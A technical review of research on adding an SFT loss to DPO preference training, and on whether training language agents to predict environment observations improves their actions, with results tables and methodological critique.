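H_c·H_r − H_c·H_c

A high score means that lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, the probability of the chosen responses always fell more for groups with higher scores. Neither the number of words that differed between the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states alone predicted the size of this drop.

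The effect can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the loss did.

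### Adding an SFT term to DPO

The SFT loss rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability:

L = L_DPO − α·log π(y_c | x)/|y_c|

where |y_c| is the response's length in tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and α = 1. In the two cases with a DPO loss of 0.31, the extra term falls by 0.04 if the chosen response gains 4 in log-probability and rises by 0.05 if it loses 5. Training now has a reason to prefer the first case.

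In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested this loss on reasoning problems. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write up to 30 solutions to each problem, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. They trained the model on these pairs and used the new model to write solutions for the next round. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

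| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The first-round model was trained on the same pairs as the DPO model, so the ablation isolates the effect of the SFT term fairly well. The term added 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and 5.3 on MATH. Running SFT first and then DPO gave no such gain, so the two losses need to be applied together. On MATH, however, SFT alone gave most of the improvement.

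Pang and colleagues suggest that the SFT term helps by stopping the chosen solutions from becoming less likely. The GSM8K results fit this explanation, since the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell under DPO and rose when the SFT term was added. On the other two datasets, it rose slightly even under DPO alone. Yet DPO left the MATH score no higher than before training, so preventing a fall in likelihood can't fully explain why the term helps on MATH.

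The benefit may also depend on the data. Pang and colleagues used pairs that came mostly from the model being trained, and they say it is unclear whether the added loss is necessary when the responses come from elsewhere. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding the same kind of loss to an iterative form of DPO made its mathematics agents worse.

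### The SFT loss as a defence against over-optimisation

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derives the SFT term from a problem with limited data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only label says that a is better than b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that picks c half the time can still minimises the loss. Adding the SFT term, −log π(a), favours a over c because this term is lowest when the policy always picks a.

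The general argument asks for the policy that does best against a hostile reward model. The adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to a baseline, such as the chosen responses, but pays a price if the function fits the preference labels badly. This makes the policy cautious about responses that the labels say little about. For a fixed reward function, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty has a known formula, the same one that DPO uses. Substituting it turns the problem into

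minimise L_DPO − η·β·E[log π(y_c | x)]

where η sets the adversary's strength. The Generalizable Reward Model rests on a similar contest, but its developers had to replace the adversary's best policy with a separate language head. In DPO, that policy is the one being trained, so the derivation matches practice more closely.

Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the learned policy and any policy the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The proof assumes the true reward is among the functions the adversary can choose. Deriving the simple loss also requires swapping the order in which the policy and the adversary choose, which is valid only under a condition close to convexity that real networks may not meet.

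Changing β can't replace the SFT loss. For a given pair, DPO pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal force, and β changes only the size of that force. Suppose a unit push on the chosen response raises its log-probability by 1, while a unit push against the rejected response lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 1.5 because the two responses share features. The net effect on the chosen response is −0.5 times the force, which is negative for any β. Adding an SFT push of more than half DPO's force makes the net effect positive.

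DPO's gradient is scaled by β·(1 − P), where P is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the human's choice. With β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.05 at the start of training to 0.01 when P reaches 0.9, so an SFT loss with a weight barely large enough at the start later outweighs the preference loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that a weight large enough to correct DPO fully lets the SFT loss dominate training.

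The gains were small in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the SFT term to the DPO policy in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each model was tested on only 150 examples, so chance could explain either result. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. Liu and colleagues also cite the higher probability of the chosen responses as evidence of less over-optimisation, but this is weak evidence because the SFT loss raises that probability directly.

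### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

Open recipes differ on whether to add a language-modelling loss. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a model that evaluates other models' responses, was trained using DPO with an SFT term. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, but didn't report a weight of 0, so the search doesn't show whether the term helped. The Polish model in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) was trained using DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows the SFT term as a single setting in TRL, an open training library.

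*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the OLMo recipe's loss, which instead divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length and uses β = 5. The description includes no SFT term. Dividing by length stops long responses from dominating the loss, but the chosen response can still become less likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning works better after DPO than after SFT alone, and that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses is critical. These ablations support including a DPO stage, but they don't test adding a language-modelling loss to it.

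*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that a model can lose other abilities even when the chosen responses stay about as likely. Yuan trained Qwen3.5 4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT weight of 0.5. The probability of the chosen responses barely changed, and more than 96% of the increase in the margin between chosen and rejected responses came from making the rejected ones less likely. Averaged over eight seeds, accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.5 at writing tool calls, and by 30 at assigning a query to one of five categories.

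The preference pairs included neither extraction nor category tasks, so missing coverage alone doesn't explain which ability suffered. Yuan suggests that the short category labels differed most from the long answers that the training favoured. The study has no version without the SFT term, so we can't tell whether the term reduced the damage or added to it.

### Features or behaviour

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether these text losses preserve a policy's features. The studies above report probabilities, benchmark scores and judges' preferences. Razin and colleagues use hidden states to predict which pairs will cause displacement, but they don't measure what the SFT term does to the features.

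Worked examples in a prompt can reveal an ability without changing the network, so Ouyang and colleagues' scores with and without examples give indirect evidence of whether training removed an ability. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the largest model scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, it scored 35.9 to GPT-3's 35.3, so fine-tuning had changed how the model responded to the bare question but hadn't removed the ability. After PPO, examples closed much less of the gap. On SQuAD, the PPO model trailed GPT-3 by 20.6 points without examples and by 17.8 with them. PPO may have damaged the model's features, or it may have taught a style of answer that a few examples couldn't override.

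More recent work on forgetting also leaves both explanations open. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Scores on single benchmarks fell by up to 67%, while the average over all benchmarks stayed flat. With each standard defence they tried, including KL penalties and replay of other data, the score on some benchmark still fell by at least 36%. Their method keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to the original ones on inputs that needn't represent the abilities being protected, and it limited the largest drop to between 0.1% and 9.1%.

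If inputs unrelated to a task can protect performance on it, a model can keep an ability without rehearsing it. The protection presumably spreads through parameters that the tasks share, which is closer to a representational explanation. But the method constrains output probabilities, and we can't tell from a benchmark score whether the hidden states stayed the same.

A direct test would train the same policy with and without the text loss, freeze both versions, and fit a new linear layer to each version's hidden states for every task where performance fell. If the new layers performed equally well, the text loss would have protected only the policy's behaviour. If the layer fitted to the version with the text loss performed better, that loss would have preserved information in the features. A third run could let the text loss update only the output layer, which would show how much of the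 benefit requires changing the backbone.

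## Whether predicting observations makes language agents act better

Language agents, which use tools or act in text environments, can't know in advance how the environment will respond, so the argument for predicting the next state should apply better to them than to models that write a single response. However, nearly all the studies of this idea train agents on demonstrations, task success or the predictions themselves rather than on preferences, so they provide only indirect evidence about training on human judgements.

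Most of these papers use the same simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks, such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of science experiments, and WebShop is a mock online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. An observation is the text that the environment returns after an action.

### What pretraining leaves to learn

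Prediction can teach an agent about an environment only if pretraining hasn't already done so. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven commercial models with two small models fine-tuned on recorded episodes. The best commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted ALFWorld's next observation exactly 64.7% of the time, or 77.0% with three examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 40,000 episodes, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 99.9%. On WebShop, the best commercial model reached 66% and the fine-tuned one 79%. These gaps overstate the missing knowledge because exact matching counts harmless differences in wording as errors, but an agent could still have something to learn.

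Li and colleagues also trained an agent to predict observations before training it on demonstrations and then on rewards. This agent finished with higher success on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld than one trained without the prediction stage.

### Predicting the results of other actions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested this kind of warm-up more widely, under the name implicit world modelling. Demonstrations show only what happens after an expert's actions. The researchers therefore returned to each state in the demonstrations, had the agent propose several other actions, carried them out and recorded the results. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and receive an error message. The agent first learns to predict the results, with the loss

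L = −log p(next observation | state, action)

and then learns to copy the expert's actions with the same network.

The researchers also tried self-reflection, in which the agent uses the results to explain why the expert's action was better, then learns to write the explanation and the action together. The table shows success rates in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, except for SearchQA, where the score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

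| Environment | Imitation only | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (web tasks) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

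Implicit world modelling outperformed imitation for all three models in all eight environments, by 0.9 to 18.4 points, with the same number of training steps. On out-of-distribution ALFWorld tasks, it raised the 8B model's success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. In the three environments where Zhang and colleagues added GRPO, agents first trained with implicit world modelling still outperformed those without it, although the gap sometimes narrowed.

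These results are clearer evidence for having agents try other actions than for having them predict the outcomes. Self-reflection did better than implicit world modelling in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and environment, worse in nine and equally well in two. The explanations do seem to benefit from real outcomes, since the 8B model's success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below imitation alone, when it learned from explanations written without them. But the main experiments include no agent trained to predict the wrong outcomes, so they can't separate the effect of learning about the environment from other effects of the warm-up.

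### Adding the prediction loss to reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, every action produces a new observation that the agent could learn to predict. *ECHO* (2026) adds a next-token loss on the observations to GRPO's loss on the actions:

L = L_GRPO + λ·L_observation

Training a language agent to predict observations departs from the standard practice of leaving the environment's replies out of the loss. It adds little computation, because the network already computes the necessary token probabilities.

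*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called PaW, which is designed to avoid training on noise. Observations contain product codes and other strings that no model could predict, and the ordinary loss produces the largest gradients on them. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p. PaW replaces −log p with the loss 1 − p, which reduces the gradient to p·(1 − p). For a product code with p = 0.01, the gradient falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also skips tokens whose probability is already above 0.2, and uses only the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain of its action.

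The weight λ shrinks as the agent improves. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the agent's average return on a task to the highest possible return. If the agent is rewarded only for success and succeeds in six of eight attempts, the weight is 0.25.

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state.

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, without PaW | ALFWorld, with PaW | WebShop, without PaW | WebShop, with PaW |
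|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 70.0 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GiGPO | 87.6 | 90.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 | 91.8 | 73.8 | 76.7 |

The larger model gained less in every pairing. On question answering with a search tool, average gains were only 0.9 to 3.0 points. The biggest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B on WebShop, which scored 4.0% with GRPO alone and 62.2% with PaW. GRPO alone failed there because the model almost never earned a reward.

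Replacing PaW's loss with the ordinary next-token loss lowered the 1.5B model's success rate to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below the rates for GRPO alone.

Lu and colleagues also ran two mismatched-target controls with the 1.5B model and GRPO. When they paired actions with the wrong observations, the agent reached 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. It retained over a quarter of the ALFWorld gain but less than a tenth of the WebShop gain. The scores with random tokens as targets were 69.8% and 60.8%, about the same as for GRPO alone.

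PaW's loss makes the random-token control hard to interpret. The model assigns almost no probability to a random token, so p·(1 − p) is close to zero and the loss barely trains the network. Shuffled observations are plausible text, so they provide better evidence that the correct outcomes matter. Neither control covers the Llama result, where any change that led to a few early rewards might have been enough.

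### Choosing what to predict

An observation may be predictable but contain little that the agent needs. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose Agent-Authored World Modeling (AAWM), which trains the agent to predict a text about its next decision instead of the next observation. To create this text, the agent first lists three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A search finds relevant transitions from other episodes, and a 30-billion-parameter model uses them to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent learns to write the resulting text from the current state alone. It then trains on 32 demonstrations and, in the full procedure, with GRPO.

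| Model and stage | Environment | No warm-up | Next-observation prediction | AAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, after demonstrations | ALFWorld | 12.0 | 3.1 | 24.7 |
| 1.5B, after demonstrations | WebShop | 4.2 | 2.1 | 10.7 |
| 1.5B, after GRPO | ALFWorld | 74.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| 1.5B, after GRPO | WebShop | 59.4 | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| 7B, after GRPO | ALFWorld | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| 7B, after GRPO | WebShop | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 |

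Warming up the 1.5B agent with next-observation prediction before GRPO left it worse off than no warm-up, although the same kind of warm-up always helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Thirty-two demonstrations may be too few for a model trained to write observations to relearn writing actions. Results also varied by environment. When Cai and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on four environments at once, next-observation prediction raised ScienceWorld success from 70.2% to 79.8% but lowered WebShop success from 94.5% to 83.0%, while AAWM improved results in all four.

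AAWM still outperformed next-observation prediction when both had the same number of target tokens, and when the 7B agent wrote its own targets. The targets weren't always accurate, though. A panel of three language models judged that the evidence supported 80% of a sample, and human reviewers judged that it supported 70% of a smaller sample. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice in reasoning about a decision. Pairing each state with a target written for a different state would help test this.

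*Model What Matters* (Ran, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects parts of observations as prediction targets and keeps their original wording. Its method, DGS-WM, splits search results into sentences and web pages into blocks such as product cards. It scores each part by the average log-probability per token of the agent's actual next response, computed as if the agent had seen only that part. Parts that score more than half a standard deviation above the mean become targets.

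Suppose five sentences score −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −1.1 and −0.4. The mean is −0.96 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the threshold is about −0.82 and the agent learns to predict only the last sentence. The loss also gets less weight as the agent's predictions improve.

The table compares DGS-WM with *ECHO*, which predicts whole observations. The question-answering scores are percentages of exact matches, and multi-hop questions require facts from several documents.

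| Model | Task | GRPO | With ECHO | With DGS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Single-hop questions | 44.6 | 44.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Multi-hop questions | 18.9 | 17.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | WebShop | 37.8 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Single-hop questions | 45.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Multi-hop questions | 35.8 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | WebShop | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |

In 12 further comparisons with other models and algorithms, DGS-WM always beat reinforcement learning alone, while ECHO did worse than reinforcement learning alone in five. All five involved a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and PaW's ordinary-loss ablation also harmed a model of that size. Predicting whole observations may mainly hurt small models.

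Some of the differences also depend on a few questions. ECHO lowered the 1.7B model's multi-hop average by 1.2 points, but five questions in Bamboogle, a 125-question test, account for 1.0 of those points. Ran and colleagues compare selected parts with whole observations, but not with the same number of parts chosen at random, so shorter targets might help just by interfering less with the reward, whether or not the selected parts are relevant.

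### State prediction on Rubik's cubes

None of these agent studies directly measures whether prediction improves the features the agent uses to act. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) does, using small transformers trained from scratch to solve Rubik's cubes. The network receives the scrambled cube and the moves so far, but not the cube's colours after each move, so it has to track them internally.

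One version learned only to copy optimal solutions. Another first learned to predict the colours after random moves, and a joint version learned to predict the colours and the next move together. The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 cubes that each network solved within three moves of the shortest solution.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then GRPO on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
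| Copying only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colour prediction, then copying | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Both together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Most of the advantage was there before GRPO. The network that learned to predict colours before learning to copy scored 8.8 points higher than the one that only learned to copy, and GRPO widened the lead to 11.0 points.

Linear probes recovered the colours more accurately from the hidden states of the networks trained to predict them. The researchers then altered the hidden states to represent a different cube. The networks trained on colour prediction were more likely to switch to a good move for the new cube, which is evidence that they used the colour representations to choose moves.

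To link the features to gains from GRPO, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each cube size with different amounts of colour prediction. The correlation between probe accuracy and those gains was 0.80 for 2×2×2 cubes and 0.35 for 3×3×3 cubes. Leaving out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised it to 0.94 and 0.84, so the strong result for the larger cube depends on excluding them. On the smaller cube, those networks solved almost nothing before GRPO, so they earned hardly any reward to learn from.

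The correlation doesn't prove that better features caused the larger gains, because the networks with better features also had more training. When colour prediction and copying had to share a fixed dataset, the best results came from giving colour prediction about an eighth of it. These networks resemble a robot's encoder more than a language model, since they started with random weights and had exact labels for the hidden state.

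### An audit with wrong targets and random rewards

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether language agents need correct targets to benefit from this kind of training. They mainly studied the method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which rewards a model for its predictions. The model reads a recorded history and an action, reasons about the action's effect, and predicts the next observation in writing. In their tests, a prediction earns 1 if its embedding, a vector meant to capture its meaning, has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the target's, and 0 otherwise. GRPO trains the model on these rewards. The model doesn't practise choosing actions, so any improvement in its actions is a side effect of learning to predict.

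Rewarding a predicted observation for being similar in meaning to the actual one avoids penalising different wording. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes other options, including rewarding a prediction if it would lead the agent to the same next action as the actual observation. It describes training world models by reinforcement learning as less mature than training them by supervised learning.

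Che and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 20,000 transitions under three conditions. The correct-target model was rewarded for matching the true observation, and the mismatched-target model for matching a real observation from a different transition. In the coin-flip condition, each response received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content.

The researchers also tested self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model has the next observation in its prompt, and the trained model learns to match the copy's token probabilities without that observation.

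Each agent attempted every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, and pass@64 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once. The agents played ALFWorld both with and without a list of the actions currently allowed. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, with list | Pass@64, with list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
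| None | 45.8 | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, correct targets | 57.0 | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 |
| GRPO, mismatched targets | 27.3 | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 |
| Distillation, correct targets | 59.1 | 29.3 | 73.0 | 4.8 | 44.9 |
| Distillation, mismatched targets | 43.8 | 26.7 | 75.5 | 4.9 | 40.2 |

With the list, mismatched targets preserved 89% of the improvement in pass@1, and coin flips preserved 73%. Correct targets did no better than mismatched ones once the agents had eight attempts per task. Without the list, correct targets gave the worst results of the three GRPO conditions on both measures, though still far better than no training. Distillation results also depended little on whether the targets were correct.

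In ScienceWorld, which provides no list, correct targets raised prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, and mismatched targets lowered it to 10.1%. Pass@1 was 0.7% without training, 1.7% with correct targets, 1.1% with mismatched targets and 1.3% with coin flips. Pass@64, in the same order, was 9.5%, 11.5%, 14.5% and 16.0%. Correct targets gave the highest pass@1, but every agent failed on nearly every attempt, so this is a poor test of how much correct targets help.

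### Less looping and fewer invalid actions

Much of the gain on ALFWorld seems to come from agents no longer getting stuck. With the list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions. Training on correct targets cut this to 3.3%, mismatched targets to 2.1% and coin flips to 1.9%. Without the list, it fell from 66.3% to 11.2%, 6.1% and 4.7%, respectively. In ScienceWorld, looping fell less, from 48.2% to between 38.9% and 46.2%.

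Even with the list, the untrained agent also failed to carry out an action on 63% of its steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the GRPO agents. According to a language model's classification, the GRPO agents weighed alternatives before acting on 9.7% to 12.7% of their steps, compared with 7.7% for the untrained agent.

It is unclear why coin flips help. If the reward doesn't depend on the response, every response has an average advantage of zero, so on average the reward doesn't push the policy in any direction. Clipping can turn random rewards into a systematic bias, but Che and colleagues updated the model only once on each batch, so clipping should rarely have taken effect. Their GRPO settings also include a small bonus for varied outputs, which could broaden the agent's search whatever the reward. Training with this bonus and no reward would show how much it contributes.

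Another control shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for the same input. With the list, shuffling lowered pass@1 from 37.3% to 28.4% for correct targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched targets. So giving each prediction its own score helped even when the target was wrong, perhaps because text that looked like an ALFWorld observation still scored higher.

Pass@64 was 12 to 16 points lower with shuffled scores than with coin flips, although neither carries information about which response was better. One possible reason is that shuffling changes nothing when all eight scores are the same, whereas coin flips almost always produce a mixture. Since results can differ this much between two uninformative rewards, it is risky to attribute smaller differences to what the model learned from the targets.

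The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with coin-flip rewards on VisualWebArena, where agents work from screenshots of websites. Pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, or ten more tasks out of 201, and pass@1 rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. They didn't train an agent on correct targets there, so the test shows that random rewards can help, but not whether correct predictions would help more.

### How far the audit reaches

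The audit used only Qwen 2.5 models, which are also known to improve under random rewards in mathematics. The result might not hold for models without this tendency. The audit also appears to use one training run per condition. In the paper that introduced the reward, three runs with correct targets had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the gap of less than three points between correct and mismatched targets could be noise.

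The model also learned surprisingly little about ALFWorld from correct targets. Its prediction accuracy was 57.0%, only about four points higher than when the targets were coin flips. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model predicted 99.9% of observations exactly, although it was given a full description of the starting state. The audit shows that agents can improve without accurate predictions, but it doesn't show how well an agent would act with almost perfect predictions of ALFWorld.

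Shuffling the observations in PaW's controls removed most of its gain, which is nearly the opposite of the audit's result. The two findings are compatible because the baselines differ. The audit compares trained agents with an untrained one that often loops and produces invalid actions, and many kinds of training might correct those faults. PaW's baseline has already learned from task success, so an auxiliary loss has to improve on that. PaW also trains directly on the observation's tokens instead of using the prediction as a reward or in distillation.

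The audit therefore casts most doubt on comparisons with an untrained model. It doesn't test the stronger claim in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, that combining prediction rewards with task-success rewards beats task-success rewards alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench, a test of tool use. Repeating that comparison with mismatched targets would test it. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the audit. Among the other agent studies, only PaW's main experiments include a comparable control.

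### A comparison with preference pairs

The closest link to preference training is a smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs made from the same trial actions, with the expert's action as the chosen response and the agent's other actions as the rejected ones. The success rate was 53.1% on WebShop and 82.8% on ALFWorld, higher than with imitation alone but lower than the 58.6% and 85.9% for implicit world modelling. These are DPO's best scores before it collapsed, which happened within tens of steps.

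The results of an action may therefore teach an agent something that a preference label doesn't. But the labels rest on the assumption that the expert's action is always better, which is wrong when another action would have worked equally well. The comparison also leaves out the SFT term that made DPO work better on reasoning problems. Most importantly, it compares prediction with preference training but doesn't test them together. A direct test would be to train agents on human preferences between whole transcripts, with and without PaW's loss, and to include a version with shuffled observations.
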